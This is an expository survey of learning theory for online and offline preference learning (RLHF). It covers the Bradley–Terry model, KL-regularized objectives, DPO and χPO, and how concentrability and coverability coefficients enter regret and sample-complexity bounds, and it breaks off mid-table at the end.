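# Coverability and Concentrability in Regret Bounds for Online Preference Learning

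## Online preference learning and its objective

Online preference learning trains a decision-maker, today usually a language model, on comparisons between pairs of responses, some or all of which the model writes during training. It is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the family of methods developers use to turn a pretrained language model into an assistant. People find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to score either one, so the learner receives their choices and must infer the scores.

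Theorists try to determine how many such choices a learner needs. Most of their results are upper bounds, and many include a coverage coefficient, such as concentrability or coverability. These coefficients measure how well one set of responses represents the responses that other models would give. Understanding where they enter the bounds requires the learning protocol, a model of the rater, the objective and a measure of performance.

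### The protocol

A policy π assigns a probability π(y|x) to each response y to a prompt x, so a language model is a policy. Training starts from a reference policy π_ref, typically the model after supervised fine-tuning on example answers. The learner chooses from a policy class Π, which in practice means one architecture with all its possible weights.

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) describes T rounds of interaction. In round t, a prompt arrives, the learner samples two responses from its current policy π_t, and a human or AI rater picks the better one. The learner adds the labelled pair to its dataset and computes a new policy π_{t+1} from all the data collected so far. Many algorithms take the second response from somewhere else. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), for instance, always draws it from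 π_ref.

Real pipelines collect comparisons in batches rather than one pair per round. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) note in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* that the teams behind Claude and Llama 2 collected new comparisons roughly weekly, and that Llama 2 began with 1.5 million open-source comparisons, which stayed in the training mixture throughout. The theory extends easily to batches, so theorists usually study the version with one pair per round.

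In offline preference learning, the learner receives a fixed set of comparisons and cannot use what it infers from them to collect more. In the setting of *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026), the data often come from π_ref itself, and the learner must return a single policy that is close to the best one. The fitting step can be identical offline and online. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, presents versions of the two that differ only in whether the responses come from π_ref throughout or from the current policy. This difference matters when π_ref almost never produces some kind of answer. An offline learner then has hardly any evidence on whether raters would like that kind of answer, which is the problem of dataset coverage, whereas an online learner can find out if its policy starts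 to produce such answers.

### A model of the rater

Most of the theory assumes that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking from paired comparisons. Each response has a hidden reward r(x,y) between 0 and R_max, and

P(y beats y' | x) = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y')), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal reward, each wins 50% of the time. With a reward gap of 1, the better response wins 73% of the time, since 1/(1 + e^(−1)) ≈ 0.731, and with a gap of 5 it wins 99.3% of the time.

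The formula depends only on differences in reward. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a given prompt leaves all the win rates unchanged, so no number of comparisons can determine the absolute level of the rewards. This is harmless because such a shift also leaves the optimal policy unchanged, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

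The flattening of the curve σ at large reward gaps is a more serious problem. Suppose the rewards of two responses exceed that of a weak answer by 5 and by 6. They beat the weak answer 99.3% and 99.8% of the time, and a learner needs many comparisons to tell those two rates apart. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen et al., 2025) traces a factor of order exp(R_max) in earlier guarantees to this flattening. The error in an estimated reward is roughly the error in the estimated win rate divided by the slope of σ, and at a gap of R_max the slope is about exp(−R_max). The choice of the second response therefore matters, because comparing a strong response with a poor one yields little information when the strong one wins yet again.

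The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent a rater who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A more general approach drops the reward and assumes only a win probability for every pair of responses. The goal is then to find the unique equilibrium of a game between two policies, instead of the best policy. Wu and colleagues prove guarantees under both models, but the Bradley–Terry case is simpler and shows the role of coverage just as well.

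### The KL-regularized objective

Given a reward, one might expect the learner simply to maximize it. In practice developers add a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

J_β(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β · E[KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))].

The first average is over prompts and over responses from π. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence in the second term is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts more weight on responses that π_ref rarely gives. The coefficient β > 0 sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. Many of the papers write η for 1/β, but Xiong and colleagues write η for β itself.

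Rafailov and colleagues justify the penalty by arguing that a learned reward model is accurate only near the data it was fitted to, and that without a penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Xiong and colleagues give the example of a policy that maximizes a reward for safety without a penalty, which tends to decline every question.

The objective has an exact solution,

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

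where Z(x), the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) over all responses y, makes the probabilities add up to one. To check this, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Substituting this expression into J_β shows that the value of any policy π at prompt x is β log Z(x) − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π*(·|x)). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the only maximizer.

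Suppose there are two possible responses, a good one with reward 1 and a poor one with reward 0, and π_ref gives the good one 1% of the time. The optimal policy gives the good response only 2.7% of the time with β = 1, but 99.6% of the time with β = 0.1. Small values of β therefore matter most when the aim is to get behaviour that the reference model seldom shows.

How far can the optimal policy move from the reference? Two lines settle it:

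π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) = exp(r(x,y)/β)/Z(x) ≤ exp(R_max/β)/Z(x), because r ≤ R_max;

Z(x) ≥ 1, because r ≥ 0 makes every exponential in the sum at least 1, so the ratio is at most exp(R_max/β).

Wu and colleagues base their analysis on this bound and the matching lower bound exp(−R_max/β), with R_max = 1. The bounds apply to the optimal policy for any allowed reward, so every candidate policy gives positive probability to exactly the same responses as π_ref. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) uses the fact that any two candidates differ by a factor of at most exp(2/β) when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Without the KL term, the best policy is usually deterministic and the ratio between two candidates can be infinite.

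The bound exp(R_max/β) grows very large as β shrinks. With R_max = 1, it is 2.7 at β = 1, about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and about 10^43 at β = 0.01. It can also be very loose. In the example with two responses and β = 0.1, the actual ratio is just under 100, because no probability can exceed 1 and the ratio therefore cannot exceed 1/π_ref(y|x). But for language models this second limit is often too large to be useful, because they spread probability over so many possible texts that any particular long answer is extremely unlikely.

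The factor exp(R_max/β) comes from the distance between the optimal policy and the reference policy. It differs from the exp(R_max) of the previous subsection, which comes from the rater's flat response curve and would be present even if β were large.

### Direct preference optimization

The sum Z(x) runs over every possible response, so nobody can compute it for a language model. The method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, direct preference optimization (DPO), gets rid of it. They start from the expression for the reward above. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the terms β log Z(x) cancel:

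P(y beats y' | x) = σ(β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] − β log[π*(y'|x)/π_ref(y'|x)]).

The right-hand side contains nothing but policies. Replace π* with a trainable policy π, write y_w for the response the rater preferred and y_l for the other, and fit π by maximum likelihood. The loss to minimize is

L(π) = −Σ log σ(β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]),

with the sum over all the labelled pairs. There is no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning loop. A gradient step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, and it does so more strongly for pairs that the policy's implied reward ranks the wrong way round.

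DPO began as an offline method. Online DPO minimizes the same loss in every round on the growing dataset, then samples the next pair of responses from the resulting policy. Exploration then depends on the policy's randomness, unless the algorithm adds an exploration bonus to the loss. The DPO derivation also simplifies the theory because each policy in Π represents a hypothesis about the reward. If Π is finite, log|Π| measures how much the learner has to find out, and standard arguments extend this to infinite classes.

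### Regret and sample complexity

Regret is the total shortfall of the policies that the learner plays:

Reg(T) = Σ_{t=1..T} [J_β(π*) − J_β(π_t)].

Each term equals β · KL(π_t ‖ π*), averaged over prompts, by the identity used to find π*. A round therefore adds no regret only if π_t matches π* on the whole distribution, including the probabilities of responses that are not the best.

Each round produces two responses, but Xiong and colleagues calculate regret only for the policy that generates the first. The second sampler can therefore explore freely without increasing regret. Wu and colleagues calculate regret the same way, so low regret does not mean that raters saw only good answers.

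Sample complexity is the number of comparisons a learner needs before it can return one policy whose shortfall is at most ε. A regret bound gives a sample complexity almost for free. Suppose Reg(T) ≤ A√T for some A that does not depend on T. The average shortfall per round is then at most A/√T. At least one of the T policies is no worse than the average, and a policy picked at random from the T matches the average in expectation. The average falls to ε once

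A/√T ≤ ε, that is, T ≥ A²/ε².

Halving the tolerated error thus quadruples the number of comparisons needed. The argument is a version of online-to-batch conversion, which *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) presents for prediction problems. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially Observed Reward-States in RLHF* (2024) derives a high-probability form for RLHF with the same 1/ε² rate. Xie and colleagues return the best policy of the run, which one can identify with held-out data.

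If regret grows more slowly, like A·log T, the same division gives a better rate of about A/ε comparisons, up to logarithmic factors. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) were the first to prove a 1/ε rate for this objective, in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*. Largely the same group then proved a regret bound of order log T in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

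All these results measure regret with the KL term included. Chen and colleagues leave it out and compare the learner with the policy that has the highest plain reward. Kang uses a third measure, the reward lost by always choosing the response that the learned reward ranks first. Kang proves that if the best response beats every alternative by a fixed margin, the total loss over all rounds stays below a constant however long the learning runs. Comparing rates from different papers therefore requires checking which of these quantities each rate bounds.

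For any comparison policy π, the learner's shortfall in plain reward is at most its regularized shortfall plus β · KL(π ‖ π_ref). Keeping the extra term small requires a small β. If π has a KL divergence of 5 from the reference and the extra term may not exceed 0.1, then β can be at most 0.02. With R_max = 1, exp(R_max/β) is then about 5 × 10^21. A guarantee that contains this factor is useless for bounding the shortfall in plain reward, as Xie and colleagues point out in defence of bounds that avoid it.

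Leaving aside logarithms of T and the factor for the reward range, many of the √T guarantees have the form

Reg(T) ≤ √(C · log|Π| · T).

The conversion squares the root, so the number of comparisons the guarantee requires is proportional to C. The term log|Π| reflects the usual statistical difficulty of choosing among many hypotheses. C accounts for the mismatch between the responses the learner has already collected, to which it fits its policy, and the responses its next policy gives, on which its errors incur regret. The ratio bound permits C = exp(R_max/β) for any prompts and policy class. Whether a learner that chooses its own data can do better depends on exactly what multiplies T in these bounds.

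## Coverage of a fixed dataset, 2003 to 2026

Coverage coefficients were first used for learners that cannot choose their own data, in approximate dynamic programming. In this branch of reinforcement learning, an agent moves through a sequence of states, takes an action in each and collects rewards. The learner receives a fixed batch of recorded steps, estimates how much reward follows each action in each state, and derives a policy from those estimates. That policy may lead to states that rarely appear in the batch, where the estimates can be badly wrong.

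Munos proposed a condition that excludes this in 2003, and Munos and Szepesvári published a well-known analysis of such methods in 2008. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, use a simplified version. Let μ be the distribution of state–action pairs in the batch, and let ν be any distribution that some policy can produce after some number of steps. The condition is that

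ν(s,a)/μ(s,a) ≤ C for every such ν, every state s and every action a.

The smallest C that works is the concentrability coefficient. Chen and Jiang prove that fitted Q-iteration, a standard method that repeatedly fits a function to the observed reward plus the estimated value of the next state, needs about

n = C · log(|F|/δ) / (ε²(1−γ)⁴)

recorded steps, under a further condition on the class F of candidate functions. Here ε is the tolerated shortfall as a fraction of the largest possible value, δ is the probability of failure, and γ < 1 is the factor by which each step of delay discounts a reward. The required amount of data grows in proportion to C.

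Chen and Jiang show that a better algorithm cannot remove the need for such a condition. Any algorithm fails if the batch never contains the best action, but that shows only that data can be badly chosen, so they let the learner choose μ. Their environment is a tree of depth H with A actions at each node. Every leaf gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, except one, where the probability is 1/2 + ε. Finding that leaf takes on the order of A^H/ε² samples, even if the learner explores freely. The size of the hypothesis class cannot explain this number, because with two actions and thirty steps there are over a billion leaves, but the logarithm of the number of hypotheses is only about 21. Concentrability can explain it, because under any μ some leaf has probability at most 1/A^H, and some policy always reaches that leaf.

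Concentrability thus depends on the environment as well as the data. Chen and Jiang also describe environments in which a good μ does exist. If an unlimited variety of images comes from a small number of hidden states, some data distribution has a coefficient no larger than the number of hidden states times the number of actions. The smallest coefficient that any data distribution can achieve was later named coverability. A language model's responses form a tree like the one in the lower bound, with a branch for every possible next token, so it matters what restricts the policies.

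### From error on the data to error under a new policy

Preference learning theory usually treats a whole response as a single action. The prompts have the same distribution whichever policy answers them, so only the responses matter. For a dataset whose responses come from μ(y|x), the L-infinity concentrability of a policy π is

C_∞(π) = sup π(y|x)/μ(y|x),

where the supremum is over all prompts and responses. In most of the offline work μ is the reference policy π_ref.

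The coefficient enters the guarantees through a change of measure. Let e(x,y) be the error of a learned reward at one response. At any prompt,

E_π[e²] = Σ_y π(y|x) e(x,y)² = Σ_y μ(y|x) · [π(y|x)/μ(y|x)] · e(x,y)² ≤ C_∞(π) · E_μ[e²].

Suppose the mean squared error on the data is 0.0001, so a typical error is 0.01, and π gives some kind of answer 100 times as often as μ does. The mean squared error under π can then reach 0.01, and a typical error 0.1, if all the error is on those answers. The fitting procedure doesn't prevent this, because errors on answers that are rare in the data hardly affect the loss.

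The largest ratio is a crude summary when π itself seldom gives the response in question. Chi-square coverage averages the ratio under π instead:

C(π) = E_π[π(y|x)/μ(y|x)].

An average cannot exceed the largest value, so C(π) ≤ C_∞(π). The name comes from the chi-square divergence χ²(π‖μ) = Σ_y μ(y|x)(π(y|x)/μ(y|x) − 1)². Expanding the square gives Σ π²/μ − 2Σ π + Σ μ. The last two terms add up to −1 and the first is C(π), so

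C(π) = 1 + χ²(π‖μ).

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, call the same quantity L1 concentrability. They define the divergence with a factor of one half, so the quantity equals one plus twice the divergence. Because other authors omit this factor, constants from different papers need adjusting before they are compared.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows what this smaller coefficient can do. Write the average error under π as an average under μ:

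E_π[|e|] = E_μ[(π/μ) · |e|] ≤ √(E_μ[(π/μ)²]) · √(E_μ[e²]) = √(C(π) · E_μ[e²]),

since E_μ[(π/μ)²] = Σ π²/μ = C(π). The L-infinity coefficient gives the same bound with C_∞(π) in place of C(π). It also controls the squared error under π, which chi-square coverage does not, but for the expected reward of a policy the average error is enough.

In the earlier example with two responses, the optimal policy at β = 1 gives the good response 2.7% of the time instead of 1%, so its L-infinity coefficient is 2.7 but its chi-square coverage is only 1.03. At β = 0.1 the optimal policy almost always gives the good response, and both coefficients are about 99. The two measures differ most for policies that give an unusual response occasionally, and agree for policies that give one almost every time.

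### Covering every policy or only one

For which policies must the coefficient be small? Write V(π) for the expected reward of π and V̂(π) for the estimate from a learned reward r̂. A greedy learner returns the policy π̂ with the highest estimate. For any comparison policy π, V̂(π) ≤ V̂(π̂), and therefore

V(π) − V(π̂) ≤ [V(π) − V̂(π)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)].

The bracket with π is the amount by which the learner underrates the comparison policy, and coverage of π limits it. The bracket with π̂ is the amount by which the learner overrates the policy it chooses. Nobody knows in advance which policy that will be, and the learner is likely to choose one it overrates because it selects for high estimates. The simplest way to control this bracket is to assume all-policy concentrability, which bounds the coefficient of every policy in the class. Munos's condition is of this kind.

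The requirement can be far too strong. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) gives an example with two actions in which most of the data comes from the good one. Learning to take the good action should be easy. But the class also includes the policy that always takes the bad action, so if that action makes up 0.1% of the data, all-policy concentrability is 1,000.

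Pessimism removes the need to cover such policies. The learner computes an error bar Γ(x,y) that, with high probability, is at least |r̂(x,y) − r(x,y)| for every response, and then picks the policy with the highest average of r̂ − Γ. Three inequalities give the guarantee:

V(π̂) ≥ E_π̂[r̂ − Γ] ≥ E_π[r̂ − Γ] ≥ V(π) − 2·E_π[Γ].

The inequalities hold because r̂ − Γ never exceeds the true reward, π̂ maximizes the average of r̂ − Γ, and r̂ is at most Γ below the true reward. Therefore π̂ falls short of π by at most 2·E_π[Γ], which depends only on the error bars for responses that π gives. This is a guarantee under single-policy concentrability, and it holds for all comparison policies at once.

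If one answer appears 10,000 times in the data with an average reward of 0.7, and another appears four times with an average of 0.9, a greedy learner chooses the second. A pessimistic learner subtracts an error bar of 1/√N from the average reward of an answer that appears N times, so it compares 0.69 with 0.4 and chooses the first. It competes with every policy the data cover well, including the one that generated the data, whose concentrability coefficient is 1. However, it will pass over an excellent answer that rarely appears in the data.

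### Pessimism with comparisons

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, brought this contrast to preference data. They use maximum likelihood under the Bradley–Terry model to fit a reward that is linear in known features. In some problems, the policy that is greedy for the fitted reward provably fails, while a pessimistic version is near-optimal. Huang and colleagues restate the guarantee in the form √(poly(C_∞(π), d)/n), where n is the number of comparisons, d is the number of features, and π is the comparison policy.

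Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, drop the linear form. Their learner keeps every reward function that fits the comparisons nearly as well as the best one, then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value over that set. It can match any target policy that the data cover, using a number of comparisons polynomial in a new single-policy coefficient. They also prove lower bounds showing that some such coefficient is unavoidable. Searching over a set of reward functions is impractical for a large neural network, so neither paper supplied a method that developers could apply to language models.

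Comparisons determine only differences in reward, so accuracy on the data means accuracy on pairs of responses from μ. If the change of measure is to pairs in which both responses come from other policies, two density ratios multiply and the bound on the squared error contains C². Huang and colleagues avoid this by comparing each policy with μ separately, so that one response in every pair still comes from μ and the bound contains only one factor of C. The error is then of order √(C/n) instead of C/√n, and reaching error ε takes on the order of C/ε² comparisons instead of C²/ε².

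### What a KL penalty guarantees

Developers already use a KL penalty to limit distance from the reference policy. This penalty may supply enough pessimism to make error bars unnecessary. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) study how much coverage is necessary with such a penalty. They find that the answer differs between DPO and the older two-stage method, which fits a reward model and then optimizes a policy against it.

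The shortfall here includes the KL term. The global coverage condition bounds π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) by C_glo for all policies π. The local condition requires a smaller bound, C_KL, only for policies inside a KL ball, meaning those whose KL divergence from π_ref is at most some radius.

DPO can fail completely without global coverage. The proof uses three responses, and π_ref assigns nonzero probability only to the first two. Suppose the DPO policy's implied reward is too low by a small amount s on both of these. The policy then fits the data nearly perfectly. By the formula that connects policies and rewards, it gives each of the two responses exp(−s/β) times its optimal probability, and the remaining probability goes to the third. With s = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the third response gets 9.5%. Since π_ref never gives that response, the KL divergence is infinite and the objective is minus infinity.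 The DPO loss does not prevent this because it contains log ratios only for responses in the data.

The two-stage method computes the KL penalty on fresh samples from the policy it is training. A policy that put 9.5% of its probability on the third response would produce it and incur the penalty. Song and colleagues turn this into a bound. The final policy maximizes the learned reward minus β times the KL divergence, and π_ref, with a divergence of zero, was also available. So if the learned reward lies between −R' and R',

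KL(π̂ ‖ π_ref) ≤ 2R'/β.

The policy stays inside a ball of that radius, so coverage inside the ball is enough. If the reward's mean squared error on the data is e², the shortfall is of order C_KL · e for the two-stage method and C_glo · e for DPO with global coverage.

The two-stage method that Song and colleagues call online collects no new comparisons. It samples new responses only to evaluate its learned reward and the penalty. Their separation therefore concerns regularization and provides little evidence about the value of asking raters about new responses. Song and colleagues propose a hybrid that adds a KL penalty on fresh, unlabelled samples to the DPO loss, and report that it outperforms DPO on summarization.

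The penalty in the proof is infinite only if π_ref gives some response probability zero. Language models give every text a positive probability, so in practice the penalty would be very large but finite. The positive result is also weaker than it may seem. With R' = 1 and β = 0.1, the KL ball has radius 20 and includes a policy that always gives one response to which π_ref assigns probability e^(−20), a density ratio of about 485 million. Policies that combine a common response with a very rare one can have even higher ratios, because KL averages the logarithm of the ratio. A policy that gives a response 1% of the time, 22,000 times as often as π_ref does, has a KL divergence of only 0.09. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio can grow exponentially, and conjecture that a KL penalty is too weak to make single-policy coverage sufficient.

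### Chi-square preference optimization

Huang and colleagues gave an example that supports this conjecture when the measure is plain reward, and a method that avoids the problem. The example has one prompt and four responses. For a dataset of n comparisons, π_ref gives a safe response a₀ with probability 1/2, two rare responses a₁ and a₂ with probability 1/(2n) each, and a poor response a₃ otherwise. The safe response has reward 1/2 and a₃ has reward 0. One rare response has reward 1 and the other has reward 0. The learner knows all of this except which rare response has reward 1.

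About 13% of the time, for large n, none of the 2n sampled responses is a₁ or a₂. Both hypotheses then fit the data equally well, and the learner may choose the wrong one, for example by taking a₂ to be the good response when it is actually a₁. No method can be expected to find a₁ from such data, but the policy that always gives a₀ has a coverage coefficient of 2, so a method with a single-policy guarantee should do nearly as well as that policy. In this example, DPO gives a₂ a weight of (1/2n)·exp(1/β) and a₀ a weight of (1/2)·exp(1/(2β)). When β is below 1/(2 log n), the exponential outweighs the factor 1/n and a₂ gets more probability than a₀. With n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, DPO gives the worthless a₂ 96% of the time.

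A larger β prevents this but keeps the policy too close to π_ref. In a version with two prompts, Huang and colleagues prove that the shortfall is then at least of order 1/log n, so no choice of β achieves the usual 1/√n. Practitioners had noticed that DPO can lower the probability of both preferred and rejected responses. This also happens in the example, where the probability of a₀ falls from 50% to about 4% and that of a₃ falls to nearly zero, although these are the only responses in the data.

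The two-stage method would fail in the same way, because it returns the same policy when given the same rewards and an exact KL penalty. The flaw is in the KL penalty, which can be small when C(π) is large, even though a policy's error bar should grow like √C(π) by the Cauchy–Schwarz bound. Huang and colleagues therefore penalize chi-square coverage directly, so their learner essentially maximizes V̂(π) − β·C(π).

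To see why this works, let e² be the mean squared error in reward differences on the data. The learner can overrate π̂ by at most about √C(π̂)·e, but it also subtracts β·C(π̂). Whatever the coverage c of the chosen policy turns out to be,

√c · e − β·c ≤ e²/(4β),

since the left side is largest at √c = e/(2β). The unknown coverage of π̂ has disappeared. The comparison policy π contributes its own statistical error and the penalty on it, which gives, up to constants,

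V(π) − V(π̂) ≤ √C(π) · e + β·C(π) + e²/β.

With β = e/√C(π) all three terms equal √C(π)·e. The mean squared error e² shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and the final bound is, again up to constants,

V(π) − V(π̂) ≤ V_max · exp(2R_max) · √(C(π) · log(|Π|/δ) / n),

where V_max limits the differences in implied reward that policies in the class can have. The exponential in R_max comes from the flat parts of the Bradley–Terry curve, and there is no exponential in 1/β. The best β depends on C(π), which the learner does not know. A β chosen without that knowledge gives a bound with C(π) in place of √C(π), so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the coverage.

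The practical method, chi-square preference optimization (χPO), needs no separate reward model. It replaces log(π/π_ref) in the DPO loss with

φ(π/π_ref), where φ(z) = z + log z,

and clips large differences. The term z comes from the chi-square penalty. The logarithm comes from a KL penalty that Huang and colleagues keep because a pure chi-square penalty can set probabilities to exactly zero, and the reward can then no longer be read off from the policy. Under the combined penalty, the optimal policy's density ratio is at most of order 1 + R_max/β, which is 11 for R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, compared with exp(R_max/β) ≈ 22,000 for KL alone. In the example with four responses, n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, solving for the χPO policy gives a₂ a probability of 0.5% and a₀ over 99%, even though the learner believes the same wrong reward.

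Huang and colleagues also compared the methods on summarization, using a language model with one billion parameters. At the common setting of β = 0.05 and one pass through the data, χPO won 56.5% of comparisons against a baseline and DPO won 55.8%, a difference within the noise. With β = 0.005 and four passes, χPO won 51.6% and DPO won 0.5%. As the theory predicts, χPO's advantage appears when a weak penalty leaves room to exploit errors in the reward. Developers can also avoid much of that damage by not training DPO with such settings.

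The results so far assume that raters' preferences follow a reward function. Huang and colleagues prove that single-policy coverage is not enough without this assumption. They construct two problems that differ only in the raters' preferences. In both, an equilibrium policy has a coverage coefficient of at most 2, but every algorithm keeps a constant gap to equilibrium in at least one of them, however much data it has. A policy is an equilibrium only if no rival beats it, so the data must also represent the rivals. Their self-play variant of χPO requires, roughly, that every policy have a strong opponent that the data cover.

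### When the penalty is part of the goal

χPO uses a penalty as a tool for getting high plain reward. If the objective includes the KL term, as J_β does, the role of coverage changes. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, start from an inequality that the 2024 work of Zhao, Ye and colleagues contained:

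J_β(π*) − J_β(π̂) ≤ (1/β) · E_π'[(r̂ − r)²].

Here π̂ is the optimal policy for the learned reward r̂, and π' is the optimal policy for some unknown mixture of r̂ and the true reward r. Because the error appears squared, the shortfall can shrink like 1/n instead of 1/√n. However, π' could lie anywhere between π* and π̂, so the 2024 analysis assumed all-policy coverage.

Pessimism solves this problem too. If r̂ is never above r, moving from π* towards π̂ shifts probability away from the responses that r̂ underrates most. The average squared error therefore falls along the way, and its value at π* is an upper bound. Zhao, Ji and colleagues obtain a guarantee with about

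D²(π*) · log N / (β·ε)

samples, where log N measures the size of the reward class and D²(π*) is a single-policy coefficient. The same rate holds for comparisons, with a definition of D² that ignores shifts in reward common to all responses to a prompt.

D² measures how far two reward functions in the class can disagree on a response, relative to their average disagreement on the data, and D²(π*) averages this over responses from π*. Unlike density ratios, D² takes generalization into account. Suppose there are three responses and every reward function in the class gives the third the sum of the rewards of the other two. Data on the first two then determine the reward of the third. Zhao, Ji and colleagues show that in such a case C_∞(π*) can be arbitrarily large while D²(π*) stays below 12. When the rewards of different responses are unrelated, D² can exceed C_∞ by a factor of the number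 of prompts times the number of responses.

Does a 1/ε rate still require coverage at all? Zhao, Ji and colleagues prove that in the worst case any algorithm needs at least on the order of

min(1/(β·ε), 1/ε²) · C · log N

samples, where C bounds the L-infinity coefficient of π* and may be as large as exp(1/(4β)). Earlier lower bounds had left open the possibility that coverage was a one-off cost, added to the statistical one. In this bound it multiplies the statistical cost.

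With a chi-square penalty in the objective, the coefficient disappears. Under this and other penalties with enough curvature, a greedy learner without error bars needs about log N/(β·ε) samples, regardless of what π_ref covers. This is because the shortfall is at most a constant times (1/β)·E_ref[(r̂ − r)²], where the average is over the data distribution, so there is no change of measure. In simulations by Zhao, Ji and colleagues, poorer coverage slowed learning under a KL penalty but made little difference under a chi-square penalty once there were enough samples.

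This looks like learning without coverage, but the penalty has changed the target. The optimal policy under a chi-square penalty stays close to π_ref, and it may have a low plain reward if the good responses are rare. To compare with a policy π in plain reward, one has to add β times its chi-square divergence to the shortfall. The total is then about

log N/(β·n) + β·C(π),

and the best β makes this √(C(π) · log N/n) up to a constant. That is the same dependence on coverage and sample size as in the guarantee for χPO. The dataset's coverage matters as soon as the goal is to match a particular policy, whether it enters through the error of the reward or through the cost of a penalty.

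Two papers from May 2026 refine the picture. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, settle the case in which the learner estimates the reward of every response separately. With S prompts, A responses and direct observations of reward, the smallest achievable worst-case shortfall after n samples is, up to logarithms, the smaller of

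S·A·C/(β·n) and √(S·A·C/n),

where C is again the bound on the L-infinity coefficient of π*. A pessimistic algorithm attains it. The 1/n rate applies when β is large compared with √(S·A·C/n), and for smaller β the penalty no longer helps. The greedy method of Wu and colleagues avoids pessimism altogether, but its guarantee contains exp(1/β), the largest density ratio that the KL term permits. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) extends the 1/ε rate to the forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), again with pessimism and single-policy coverage.

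## Coverability, 2022

An online learner has no fixed dataset to supply the denominator of a density ratio, because it collects data with a sequence of policies, each of which depends on the data gathered before it. Theorists therefore used coverage to study offline learning and bounded online regret with other quantities, many of which limit how often a learner that fits its past data can still be wrong on new data. In *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022) connected the two lines of work. They proved that an online learner can achieve low regret if some data distribution covers every policy in the class well, even though the learner neither knows that distribution nor samples from it.

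They named the relevant coefficient coverability. For a single prompt it is

C_cov(Π) = inf_μ sup_{π∈Π} ‖π/μ‖_∞,

where ‖π/μ‖_∞ is the largest value of π(y)/μ(y) over all responses y. For a given μ, the supremum is the all-policy concentrability of the previous section. The infimum then picks the best μ. Coverability is thus the concentrability that an adviser who knew everything about the problem could achieve by designing the dataset. It depends on the policy class and, in problems with several steps, on the environment, but not on any actual data.

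### A closed form

For one prompt, coverability equals the sum

S = Σ_y sup_{π∈Π} π(y),

which Xie and colleagues call cumulative reachability. The proof has two short parts.

S is at most C_cov. If μ has concentrability C, then π(y) ≤ C·μ(y) for every policy π and every response y, so sup_π π(y) ≤ C·μ(y). Summing over responses gives S ≤ C, because μ sums to one. This holds for every μ, including the one with the smallest concentrability.

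C_cov ≤ S: take μ*(y) = sup_π π(y)/S. Then π(y)/μ*(y) = S · π(y)/sup_π' π'(y) ≤ S for every policy and response.

The best dataset therefore contains each response in proportion to the highest probability that any policy gives it. If one policy gives three responses probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the highest probabilities sum to 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.1 = 1.7, and μ* is roughly (0.47, 0.47, 0.06). The coverability would be 1 if the two policies were identical and 2 if they had no response in common.

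Coverability lies between 1 and the number of policies, and it never exceeds the number of responses. Overlap between policies counts only once, so a large class can have a small coefficient. The class of all mixtures of ten fixed policies is infinite, but its coverability is at most 10, because a mixture never gives a response a higher probability than every one of the ten policies does. Since μ can be π_ref, the bound exp(R_max/β) on the density ratios of optimal policies also bounds their coverability.

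With several prompts, each prompt has its own such sum. Coverability is the largest of these sums if μ must keep the natural distribution of prompts. If μ can use a different distribution, coverability is their average, so a few difficult prompts matter less.

### Ten thousand responses

Suppose π_ref gives each of 10,000 responses with equal probability. One response has reward 1 and all others have reward 0, but the learner does not know which one is good. It faces 10,000 candidate optimal policies, one for each response that might be the good one. Each candidate gives its favoured response with probability

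p = e^(1/β) / (e^(1/β) + 9,999).

The largest density ratio between the optimal policy and π_ref is 10,000·p, and the chi-square coverage is 10,000·(p² + (1−p)²/9,999). The coverability of the candidates is also 10,000·p, because each of the 10,000 responses is the favourite of exactly one candidate and so contributes p to the sum.

| | β = 0.1 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the good response under the optimal policy | 0.688 | 0.015 |
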